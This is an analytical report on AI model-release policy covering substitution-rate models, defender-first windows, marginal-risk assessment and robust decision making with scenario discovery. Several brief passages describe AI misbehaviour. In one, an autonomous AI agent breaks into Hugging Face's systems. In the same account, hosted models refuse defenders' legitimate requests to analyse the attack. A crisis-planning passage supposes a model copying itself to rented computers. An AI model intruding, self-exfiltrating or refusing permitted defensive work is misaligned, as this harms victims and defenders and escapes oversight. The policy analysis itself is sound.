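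The developer chooses among four policies. It can host the model for approved users only (controlled access), publish the weights after a defender-first window, publish them immediately with safeguards that refuse harmful requests, or publish them immediately with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards, but that the safeguards still deter some opportunistic attackers.

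Each policy gets a score:

welfare = discounted total over time of (benefits − harm) − one-time loss.

Benefits include privacy, competition and local control. Harm rises as attackers' lead in capability over defenders grows, and opportunistic misuse adds to it. The one-time loss mainly reflects the fact that published weights cannot be recalled. At the paper's discount rate of 0.35 a year, harm two years away counts about half as much as harm today.

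The central quantities are the substitution rates, the yearly rates at which sophisticated attackers (λ_S) and defenders (λ_D) find an adequate substitute for the withheld model. Each rate is constant over time, so a group with rate λ waits 1/λ years on average. In the baseline, λ_S is 0.95 (an average wait of about 12.6 months) and λ_D is 0.70 (about 17 months). Commey chose both numbers for illustration.

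Rates for separate routes add up. Suppose, using invented figures, that the attackers' rate of 0.95 consisted of 0.60 from open-weight releases, 0.25 from distillation and 0.10 from theft. Perfect security at the developer would then remove only the 0.10 and lengthen the average wait from 12.6 months to about 14. Theft may well be a small part of the total, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. However, it also warned that current security may not stop the most capable attackers.

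### Who waits longer

Suppose a group finds a substitute at time *T* and keeps it. With a discount rate of ρ, its access from then on is worth e^(−ρ*T*)/ρ discounted years. Averaging over all the times at which a group with rate λ might succeed gives

expected access = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)].

Discounted access always rises with λ. Under restriction, attackers therefore have more of it than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster (λ_S > λ_D).

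At the baseline rates, attackers would have about 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90, compared with 2.86 for each if both had the model from the start. Withholding the model therefore reduces attackers' access by 0.77 discounted years, but it reduces the access of defenders, whom the restriction is supposed to protect, by 0.95.

An incident in July 2026 shows how that can happen. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. They completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. As Commey acknowledges, this is one case without a controlled comparison, and nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse defenders' requests or how long defenders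 need to get an exception. But it shows that defenders can have an account with the best model and still be unable to use it when they need it.

### Why faster attackers don't settle the matter

The access result compares two groups' waiting times. It doesn't include opportunistic attackers or the harm attackers do while they have the model.

Commey's second result helps to include both. If the model adds capability *q* to a group, immediate release raises that group's expected capability at time *t* by

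*q* × e^(−λ*t*),

because e^(−λ*t*) is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute by then. After one year at the baseline rates, that chance is 39% for sophisticated attackers and 50% for defenders. For opportunistic attackers, who hardly look for substitutes, it is close to 100%. Release can therefore do more for defenders than for sophisticated attackers and still do the most for petty criminals.

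Release can help attackers more than defenders even when attackers find substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence. After a year, release has added 0.68 units to the attackers' expected capability and 0.61 to the defenders'.

### The threshold for open release

To find when open release beats controlled access, Commey uses a simplified version in which harm is proportional to capability. To rearrange his formula into a more readable form, let *K* be the yearly harm that sophisticated attackers would do with the model. Let *G* be the yearly value of everything else that changes with release: wider benefits and extra protection, minus extra opportunistic misuse and the one-time loss expressed as a yearly amount.

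Controlled access prevents a fraction ρ/(λ_S + ρ) of the sophisticated attackers' harm, so open release wins when

*G* > *K* × ρ/(λ_S + ρ),

which is the same as saying that λ_S exceeds

λ* = ρ(*K* − *G*)/*G*.

Suppose, with invented values, that *K* is 10 and *G* is 3. The threshold is then 0.35 × 7/3, or about 0.82 a year, so open release is better than controlled access if attackers would find a substitute in less than about 15 months on average. That cutoff would be about 4 months if *G* were 1 and about 34 months if *G* were 5. Officials could therefore agree on the attackers' speed and still disagree about release because they value the other effects differently.

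There is no threshold when *G* is zero or negative. Opportunistic misuse or the permanent loss then outweighs all the benefits of release, so controlled access is better however fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes. There is also no threshold when *G* is at least as large as *K*, because open release is better even if attackers would never find a substitute.

The formula also covers a rival state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding the model doesn't reduce that state's capability, so *K* drops out and the decision depends only on whether *G* is positive. Withholding could still be the better choice, because thousands of less capable criminals may not have a substitute.

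### How long a defender-first window has to be

A defender-first window gives selected defenders an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders finish. The chance that a defender finishes around time *t* is proportional to μe^(−μ*t*), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute is e^(−λ_S*t*). Multiplying the two and adding up from the start to the end of a window of τ years gives

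chance of a head start = μ/(μ + λ_S) × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)].

The first factor is the chance that the defender beats the attackers if the window never closes. The second accounts for the deadline.

Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5 a year, which means deployment takes about five months on average. The percentages below are calculated by putting rates into his formula and do not appear in his paper. The first column of results uses his baseline, and the other two each change one rate.

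| Length of window | Baseline (μ = 2.5, λ_S = 0.95) | Faster attackers (λ_S = 2) | Faster defenders (μ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18% | 17% | 33% |
| 90 days | 42% | 37% | 65% |
| 1 year | 70% | 55% | 84% |
| No deadline | 72% | 56% | 84% |

In a short window, the defenders' speed matters much more than the attackers'. Doubling the defenders' deployment rate raises the chance of success in 90 days from 42% to 65%, while more than doubling the attackers' rate lowers it only to 37%. Funding patch installation may therefore help more in a 90-day window than an equal effort to slow down substitutes. Extending the window from one year to forever adds almost nothing to the chance of success, because by the end of the first year either the defenders have finished or the attackers probably have a substitute.

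The calculation covers one typical defender among those selected for early access and excludes the hospitals that never got it. It also omits the benefit of late protection, although a patch installed a week after attackers get the model still prevents every attack from then on.

### A rival model of the window

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable view of early access by modelling the race between attackers and defenders in more detail. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The developer first decides how long defenders will have exclusive access to the new model. Then, in weekly rounds, a defender tries to find a flaw and write, test and ship a patch, while an attacker tries to find the same flaw and turn it into an attack. Once the patch ships, the attacker can also work backwards from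 it. Users take about nine weeks to install a patch.

No one has measured how likely each step is to succeed in a given week, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the chances from benchmark results. By those estimates, a defender using Claude Mythos Preview would need about 10 weeks on average to ship a patch for a single flaw, and an attacker using the same model would need about 7 weeks to build an attack. An attacker with only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, would need nearly 12 weeks. Giving both sides the better model speeds both up but leaves the attacker ahead, because defenders have more steps to complete. Defenders can finish first if they get the model before attackers do.

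The best early-access window for Mythos Preview came out at 24 weeks when the two sides competed over two flaws and 12 weeks when they competed over one. Landolt and colleagues also varied the estimates to reflect disagreement among the simulated experts. Across four successive steps from one model to the next, some period of early access was best in 80% to 95% of the draws.

Those figures leave out the chance that attackers find a substitute for the new model, which Commey treats as central. In the game, attackers keep the previous model until the window closes. At Commey's baseline rate, they would have about a 35% chance of getting a substitute during a 168-day window. If their average wait were six months, which is within the AI Security Institute's measured range for open-weight hacking models, the chance would be about 60%.

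Landolt and colleagues compare early access with only two alternatives, immediate public release and an embargo that denies the model to defenders as well. They don't consider Commey's controlled access, which is permanent hosting for approved users, or put a value on privacy and competition. The length of the window depends on a cost of delay that they could not measure. Unlike Commey's formula, their game captures how each side reacts to the other and that shipping a patch helps attackers. It is good evidence that a head start can be worth having, but weaker evidence that developers can preserve one for 168 days.

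### Which policy wins, and how often

To compare all four policies, Commey replaces proportional harm with a curve on which large gaps between attackers and defenders do disproportionate damage. At the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores −1.067, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

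He then varied thirteen inputs at once, testing 2,048 combinations spread evenly across a range for each input. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6% of the combinations, the window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Of the window's 642 wins, 118 were negligible, with margins below 0.01 units, compared with a typical winning margin of 0.227.

Controlled access was the best policy at 18.3% of the points within Commey's chosen ranges. This is not the probability that it is the right policy, because the share depends on the ranges. Without any new evidence about AI, the share fell to 7.7% when he narrowed the ranges and rose to 32.3% when he widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

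As a simplified example, suppose controlled access won whenever opportunistic misuse cost more than 1.0 units a year, regardless of the other inputs. Controlled access would then win in about 12% of Commey's narrow range for that cost (0.25 to 1.10), 31% of his middle range (0.10 to 1.40), and 44% of his wide range (0 to 1.80). To treat any of these shares as a probability, an analyst would have to believe that every value in the range was equally likely and that the thirteen inputs were unrelated. Mogensen and Thorstad's objection to counting futures fully applies.

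The design is more useful for showing which inputs change the winning policy. Controlled access won 2.5% of points in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell only from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters of the range for attacker substitution, but from 31.5% to 6.5% as the assumed benefits of openness grew. The number of petty criminals and the value of open access may therefore deserve more attention than the debate about how quickly China or a criminal group could match a withheld model. That conclusion also depends on the ranges, but analysts can check it using scenario discovery, which searches for the conditions under which each policy fails.

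### How far the assumptions hold

Constant rates simplify the mathematics, but they fit neither side of the race well. They imply that attackers are as likely to find a substitute on the first day as on any later day they are still looking, but open-weight developers usually need months to catch up. If a substitute always arrived after exactly six months, a defender would have a 46% chance of finishing first within a 90-day window, compared with 37% if attackers had a constant rate with the same average. Short windows may therefore be better than the formula suggests.

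For defenders, assuming a constant rate has the opposite effect and understates how many flaws stay open. Verizon found that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were using, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 4.6 a year. At that rate, only 1% of flaws would still be open after a year, but Verizon found about 8%. A model that uses an average deployment speed therefore misses the slow organisations, which are the most likely to suffer an attack.

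Commey also makes the simplifying assumption that one group's success in finding a substitute is independent of another's, although a new open-weight model reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. This assumption doesn't affect the access result, which compares averages that don't depend on whether the two groups succeed together. It does affect the 2,048-point comparison, because shared releases make it rarer for attackers to have a substitute while defenders have none, which is the most damaging situation on Commey's curve. Assuming independence therefore makes controlled access look somewhat worse than it should.

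Treating access as all or nothing is harder to defend. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on July 27, 2026, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which few hospitals or petty criminals have. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that open weights replace the price of hosted access with the costs of computing, engineering and checking the results. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) likewise expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. Some of them work for Z.AI, which makes the open-weight GLM models, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the largest open models do need a lot of hardware.

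Commey tested part of this problem by adding a delay of up to nine months between the release of the weights and their effective use. At his baseline, immediate safeguarded release then beat the defender-first window only if defenders started using the model sooner than sophisticated attackers did. In this test, opportunistic misuse still began on the day of release, which probably overstates the early harm from a model as large as Kimi K3, at least until someone publishes a smaller version or rents out access without safeguards.

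All the values behind the scores are assumptions, and the discount rate deserves more scrutiny than it gets. Commey keeps it at 0.35 in every run. At that rate, with the baseline attackers, controlled access prevents 0.35/1.30 of the sophisticated attackers' discounted harm, or about 27%. At a rate of 0.05 it would prevent only 5%, because a delay of about a year matters little if the harm then continues for decades. A high rate makes sense for a model that will be obsolete in a few years, but not for valuing a possible pandemic. Commey also always assumes that open weights bring greater benefits than controlled access, except where he sets the two equal. None of his ranges covers the view that open release does more to spread fraud than to spread competition.

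Finally, people respond to policy. Commey lets each group choose how hard to look for a substitute, based on the value of access and the resources the search requires, but this effort doesn't depend on how strict the restriction is or what the other groups do. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without supervised alternatives push users towards smuggled hardware, offshore providers and private copies that nobody monitors. His strongest evidence concerns chips, including a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia processors, so it supports the claim about withheld models only by analogy. If the claim is right, restricting a model raises λ_S, and estimates made beforehand will overstate how long the restriction delays access.

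Developers also respond to policy. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) models a company's decision to publish its weights and finds that a larger lead in quality over open rivals favours staying closed. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) lets developers adjust how open their models are in response to the rules. Both papers study commercial outcomes rather than attacks, but they describe the decisions that produce many of the substitutes in Commey's model. For example, a rule that handicapped the leading closed developers could shrink their lead and make publishing more attractive. Nobody has yet combined these incentives with a model of attackers and defenders, so analysts should test rates that change with the policy as well as rates that don't.

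### Marginal risk and its baseline

Commey's model quantifies one part of Kapoor and colleagues' earlier argument that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk over existing tools. In their six-step assessment, the analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties. They applied this assessment to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

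In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for making sexual images of people without their consent. The first judgement was reasonable for the models of the time, but it rested on stated assumptions, including that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, and it needs reassessing after the hacking results of 2026. They also acknowledged that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. Commey's welfare score includes both, but only by assuming values for them.

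The result of a marginal-risk assessment depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares two baselines, a world without modern AI and a world that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Suppose each new model adds 10% to the risk from the models before it. Each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times as high as at the start. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one.

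Some developers compare their models' risks with those of competitors' models. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework allowed the company to use marginal risk relative to competitors to justify deployment, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research group GovAI, warns that one company with weak safeguards could then lead many others to lower theirs. Developers may also misjudge a rival's model. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, grow with the number of users even if a similar product already exists.

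Commey's threshold has the same weakness when officials apply it to one release at a time. Suppose attackers' substitution rate is 0.70 in the invented example with a threshold of 0.82, so controlled access is the better choice. Then one developer publishes a comparable model anyway, and the rate for the next generation rises to 0.90 because attackers can build on what they downloaded. Open release is now the better choice for the next model, and publishing it raises the rate again. Each later decision may be correct given the substitutes available by then, but the first release did more harm than its assessment showed because it also weakened the case for withholding every later model.

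## Robust decision making across thousands of futures

Commey ran four release policies through 2,048 combinations of assumptions and counted how often each came out best. In robust decision making, analysts use a similar set of runs to find the futures in which a strategy that officials are considering does badly. They then work out what those futures have in common and try to improve the strategy. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this running the analysis backward. It lets a minister ask what someone would have to believe to reject one option in favour of another.

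### Framing the decision

Before any computer modelling, officials, experts and representatives of those affected draw up four lists: the uncertainties outside their control, the policy levers they could use, the relationships that link levers and assumptions to outcomes, and the measures of success. Opponents can often agree on the lists, because they can list a future without having to think it likely. For a release decision, the lists might look like this.

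| List | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Outside uncertainties | Capability growth, including sudden jumps; open developers' access to chips and to other models' answers; how often tests miss a dangerous model; how many petty criminals would use an open model; patching speed and the share of systems nobody patches; the value of open access |
| Policy levers | No action; 30 or 60 days of testing, with or without power to block; a defender-first window of 30, 90 or 180 days; money for patching and DNA screening; combinations of these |
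| Relationships | A model that calculates when each group gets a comparable capability, how much protection defenders have installed by then, and the resulting harm and benefit |
| Measures of success | Damage from attacks; deaths; benefits lost to delay; public spending; the largest developers' share of the market |

Commey adds all the measures into one welfare score. A full study could keep them separate, so that officials who care most about deaths and officials who care most about competition could use the same runs.

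When data is missing, analysts can still test a range of values. Commey names six quantities that nobody has measured, including how often hosted models block legitimate security work and how much extra protection results when many more people take part in defence. By testing wide ranges for all six, analysts can see which ones would change the decision and measure those first.

### Running every strategy in every future

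Testing every combination is rarely practical. Thirteen inputs with only three possible values each make 3^13 futures, or about 1.6 million. Analysts therefore test a sample, often chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into as many equal slices as there are runs and uses each slice once. Even 200 runs then cover the whole of each range. The resulting database records the assumptions and the score on every measure for each strategy in each future.

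Because every strategy faces the same futures, analysts can also calculate each strategy's regret in each future. Commey's published results include the winner and its typical margin but not each policy's regret, and a count of winners can be misleading. In an invented example, open release scores 10 in half of the futures and −10 in the rest, controlled access does the reverse, and a defender-first window scores 8 in all of them. The window never wins, but its regret is only 2 in every future, while each of the other policies has a regret of 20 in half of them.

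Commey's program also picks the window length, from zero to two years, that works best in each future, but a government has to announce a length before it knows which future it is in. The window's 31.3% share of wins is therefore the most that any single fixed length could have achieved, and the share for a 90-day window may be much lower. A full study would treat 30, 90 and 180 days as separate strategies and test each one in every future.

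### Finding the conditions for failure

Scenario discovery needs a definition of failure, such as a limit on damage or on regret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government is considering a 60-day hold on each new model, during which selected defenders can use the model. The policy breaches the limit in 400 of 2,000 futures.

Finding what those 400 futures have in common takes an algorithm, usually the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM searches for a "box", a set of limits on a few inputs that encloses many failures and few successes.

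PRIM starts with a box containing all 2,000 futures, 400 of which (20%) are failures. It then tests cutting a thin slice, typically about 5% of the futures, from either end of each input's range. If the 100 futures with the longest open-weight lags include 4 failures, cutting them would leave 396 failures in 1,900 futures (20.8%). If the 100 with the fastest patching include 9, cutting them would leave 391 (20.6%). PRIM makes the cut that leaves the highest percentage of failures, then repeats the process on the smaller box. It is "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor cut does little damage.

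After 27 cuts, about 500 futures remain. In this example they all have a lag below about nine months and need more than about 38 days to patch half of the affected systems. The other inputs can take any value. The box contains 300 failures, and analysts judge it by two scores:

coverage = failures in the box / all failures = 300/400 = 75%

density = failures in the box / all futures in the box = 300/500 = 60%.

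Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box, and density is the share of futures inside the box in which the policy fails. Outside the box, the policy fails in only 100 of 1,500 futures, or 6.7%. Officials can discuss a specific danger, a short lag combined with slow patching, instead of a general 20% failure rate.

Raising one score usually lowers the other. If the analyst stopped cutting earlier, the box might hold 1,000 futures, 360 of them failures, for 90% coverage but only 36% density. With more cuts, it might hold 200 futures, 160 of them failures, for 40% coverage and 80% density. A government that wants early warning would prefer the larger box, and one deciding when to abandon the policy would prefer the smaller. Analysts can also remove the first box's futures and run PRIM again on the rest. The remaining 100 failures might involve tests that missed a dangerous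 model.

With many inputs and few failures, PRIM can put a limit on an input that appears to matter only by chance. Analysts check for this by repeating the search on random subsets of the database and seeing whether the same limits reappear.

A box also fits some problems badly. Whether defenders finish before attackers depends on the difference between two times, so failures may lie on one side of a diagonal line, which separate limits on the two times describe poorly. For example, a six-month lag could be safe if patching is fast, and an eighteen-month lag could be unsafe if patching is very slow. Analysts can add the difference as an input and use PRIM to find a limit on it.

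#### Dependence on the ranges

The choice of ranges determines the overall failure rate, but it can affect the box much less. Suppose someone extends the range for the lag and adds 2,000 futures with very long lags, 20 of which are failures. The policy's failure rate drops from 20% to 10.5% (420 of 4,000 futures), although there is no new evidence about AI. The box's density stays at 60%, and its coverage falls only from 75% to 71% (300 of 420 failures).

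This protection is partial, because the density would change if the analyst drew more futures from one corner of the box, and PRIM can't find a failure that lies outside the sampled ranges. In a forum discussion titled *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a supporter of these methods concedes that the charge of arbitrariness is justified, but replies that some ways of selecting futures are better than others. Having opponents of a policy set some of the ranges would help. Officials should know whether a box appears under only one side's ranges before they rely on it.

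### Weighing trade-offs and trying again

Once analysts know which conditions make a strategy fail, they can hedge by changing the strategy to work better under those conditions, or shape by making the conditions less likely. For the 60-day hold, paying hospitals to install patches is mainly a hedge against a short lag, while tighter chip controls are an attempt to lengthen it.

Suppose the government adds a patching fund that costs 3 units in every future. The revised policy fails in 110 of the futures in the box instead of 300, and in 80 of the others instead of 100. If each failure costs 40 units, the fund saves an average of 190/500 × 40 = 15.2 units inside the box and 20/1,500 × 40 = 0.53 units outside it. Let *b* be the probability that the real future falls inside the box. The fund is worth its cost when

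15.2*b* + 0.53(1 − *b*) > 3,

which means *b* has to exceed about 17%. Advisers who put it at 25% and 70% can both vote for the fund. As with the thresholds in Lempert and colleagues' earlier work, the calculation treats all the futures within each group as equally likely.

The revised policy still fails in 190 futures, so the analysts run PRIM on those. The new box might show that funding for patches achieves little when the lag is under four months, which would be a reason to give defenders access earlier. The cycle ends when the next improvement costs more than officials are willing to pay, or when no lever on the list helps.

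### The Colorado River study

One of the largest public applications was a study of the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people in the southwestern United States. Between 2010 and 2012, the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the main dams, worked with seven states to test how the river system would perform through 2060. RAND handled much of the technical analysis. The planners combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules to produce 23,508 futures. Some of the flow sequences came from historical and prehistoric records and others from climate models.

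One test of success was whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet. Under existing management, the lake failed that test in many futures. Scenario discovery traced the failures to the combination of a long-run average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. Both conditions had occurred in the historical record, so even state officials who distrusted climate projections had reason to take the danger seriously.

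The planners then compared four packages of conservation, water reuse, desalination and other projects. Each package listed its projects in order of cost-effectiveness, and the simulation started the next project whenever reservoirs or river flow fell below a set level. When supplies declined, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package that put more emphasis on the environment cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion a year but left the lake low more often. The fourth package contained only the projects that the reliability and environmental packages had in common, which limited both its cost and the protection it provided.

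*New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) reported that urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination were consistently effective. Reclamation and the states went on to develop the options with the least regret without having to agree on a climate forecast, and they could leave the more expensive and controversial projects for later.

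In many plausible futures, none of the study's packages was enough. Evan Bloom, one of the RAND analysts, later calculated that if severely declining supply was about 30% likely, the basin would probably need more drastic measures, such as new pricing or water markets. A release study could similarly show, for instance, that no mix of testing and patching is adequate once the lag falls below some number of weeks.

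### Evidence that the method improves decisions

RAND has applied the method to several other problems. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) used it to plan a mix of munitions. In Southern California, RAND tested the Inland Empire Utilities Agency's 2005 water plan in 200 futures. In about 120 of them, the plan's total cost was at least 20% above the original estimate. Three conditions had to occur together to cause these overruns: less rain, less of it reaching underground reserves, and a larger climate effect on imported water than the agency expected. Keeping the same early investments but reviewing them every five years cut the overruns to about 30. The agency chose a version that also added more recycling and storage, which had overruns in 25 futures.

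Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped the agency win agreement even from customers who doubted climate change. They also describe a 2007 study of whether federal terrorism insurance would save taxpayers money. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded that it would not, assuming that Congress would not compensate uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied the compensation from 0% to 100% of losses and found that the insurance saved money across most of the range, and Congress renewed the programme.

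These cases are fairly good evidence that the method can change an argument, because the insurance study reversed an official conclusion by exposing one doubtful assumption. They are much weaker evidence that the decisions turned out better. The accounts come mostly from RAND, and Congress might have renewed the insurance anyway. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) describes the length and severity of the continuing Colorado River drought as unexpected. Lake Mead fell to about 1,040 feet in the summer of 2022, and nobody can observe how low it would have been without the study.

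In 2017, Min Gong, Lempert and colleagues published a more direct test. They asked people to recommend a policy for managing a fishery, giving some of them forecasts and others a set of scenarios. Those with scenarios chose robust policies significantly more often, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst futures. However, the experiment tested how analysts present information rather than the whole procedure, and a robust choice is better only for someone who already accepts robustness as the aim.

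### How far anyone has applied it to frontier AI

Unlike in these cases, robust decision making is largely untested on frontier AI. No published study appears to have taken a release decision through the full cycle of simulation, scenario discovery and redesign. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that even established methods of risk management and hazard analysis have had comparatively limited use on frontier AI.

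The nearest exception is Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They apply the method's principles to what a government must be able to do in an AI crisis, such as shut down a model that has copied itself to rented computers. They cover four threats: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For each threat, they set three yes-or-no characteristics and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations, to make bias in the choice of scenarios easier to see. As a warning, they cite the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, where 12 of 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

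The researchers then rated whether each government capability would apply in a scenario, could be ready in time, was necessary, would work, and would have harmful side effects. They didn't combine the ratings into one score, so a government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32%.

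That last result matters for release decisions because a government can contain a hosted model but not one that people have already downloaded. However, Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they describe the rankings as tentative. They also relied on judgement, whereas the Colorado planners had a simulation. Their table doesn't include any calculation of how a 60-day hold would change the harm from an attack, so PRIM would have no outcomes to search.

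Commey's model is a more natural starting point for a full study because he supplies code that reproduces his results. Analysts could calculate each policy's regret at all 2,048 points without new data. He reports only how each policy's share of wins across those points changes with one input at a time. PRIM could show whether controlled access fails badly only when low misuse, large benefits and fast substitution coincide, or whether one of them is enough. Analysts would then need to vary the inputs he holds fixed, including the discount rate and how steeply harm rises as attackers pull ahead.

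### When the model has the wrong form

Running a model thousands of times with different inputs shows how the inputs affect the results, but it doesn't test the model's equations. If every run assumes that attackers are equally likely to find a substitute each day, the results can't show what happens when substitutes arrive in bursts.

Climate researchers have dealt with this by varying the equations too. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models by combining published accounts of economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. They found the best policy for each model, then tested each policy in all 100 models. The policy with the lowest maximum regret reached net-zero emissions by 2050. One that maximised average welfare across equally weighted models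 took nearly thirty years longer.

The reason was that emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused roughly four times as much regret, on average, as emitting the same amount too little. Most of the worst cases came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so the study identified disagreement over this effect as the scientific disagreement that mattered most to the policy. A single extreme model can determine which policy minimax regret selects, so Rennels and colleagues also ranked the policies by average regret. The result was nearly the same until 2050.

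Lempert likewise lists "model pluralism" among the central features of these methods. For a release decision, analysts could vary whether substitutes arrive at a constant rate or after a period of catching up, whether harm rises steadily or steeply with the attackers' lead, and whether attackers and defenders get new open AI models on the same day. Two versions of each assumption would make eight models. In the earlier comparison, changing only how substitutes arrive raised a defender's chance of finishing within 90 days from 37% to 46%.

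The eight models would still be a weaker check than the climate study's 100. Climate economists have published and criticised such models for decades, whereas models of AI release are few and new, and nobody has tested them against a record of past releases. The eight models might also all leave out the same factor.

### Testing a policy with a single story

Writers can sometimes find what a model leaves out by describing one future in detail. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends that a policy's supporters try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next. If they can't write such a story, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

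The group found such a flaw in its own work. It wanted a story in which the United States and China paused AI development before a certain milestone, and then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to build that technology, and changed its policy priorities to match. Random sampling would have revealed the gap only if somebody had already included verification in the model.

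The group also questions AI liability law with a story in which a company doesn't trust its own powerful internal model, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. Liability may have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it now has little influence on whether the company presses ahead. The group accepts that liability could still be useful as part of a larger package, or if deliberate misuse is the main danger.

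A story covers only one future. If a policy fails in 20% of futures, a story chosen at random would miss the failure 80% of the time, and five independent stories would all miss it about a third of the time. Writers who look for failures will do better, but they can't say how common those failures are. The AI Futures Project also warns that a detailed story can seem more likely than it is, and that readers may argue over details that don't matter. It considers a plausible success story a minimum requirement, and says policies should also work in many other futures.

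The two approaches complement each other because writers can look for causes that a simulation leaves out, and analysts can then add those causes to see how often, and in what combinations, they matter.

### Rivals who react

While writing a story, the AI Futures Project asks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone has already done what best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. This question is useful when sampling futures because a rival's release date can depend on the strategy being tested. An open developer that sees officials holding back the market leader, for example, might publish early to win the leader's customers. Analysts often treat release dates as an outside uncertainty and use the same dates for every strategy, which can miss this response.

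In the invented case, the 60-day hold fails in 60% of the futures in the box and 6.7% of the others. Suppose the hold itself prompts early releases, which move a quarter of the futures outside the box into it. Those 375 futures would produce 225 failures instead of 25, raising the total from 400 to 600. An analyst who treated release dates as fixed would understate the policy's failures by a third.

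Analysts can correct for this by giving rivals rules of behaviour instead of dates. Some rivals would keep to their schedule, some would speed up whenever officials delayed a competitor, and others would wait to distil the delayed model. Analysts would then test every strategy against every rule. The rules shouldn't all assume that rivals act sensibly, because governments sometimes act out of pride or impulse, as one reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected.

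Even this doesn't cover an adversary who studies the policy to find its weakest point. If a published analysis shows that the policy fails when the lag is short, a hostile state with a strong unreleased model can shorten the lag by releasing that model. For anything an adversary controls, the share of futures in which a policy fails is a poor measure of the danger. Officials should consider the worst result the adversary could cause and whether the adversary would gain from causing it.

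### RAND's resilience strategies

RAND's own recent proposals for advanced AI pursue robustness without this kind of computation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, will each expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Drawing on ideas that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, they advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They want the country to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

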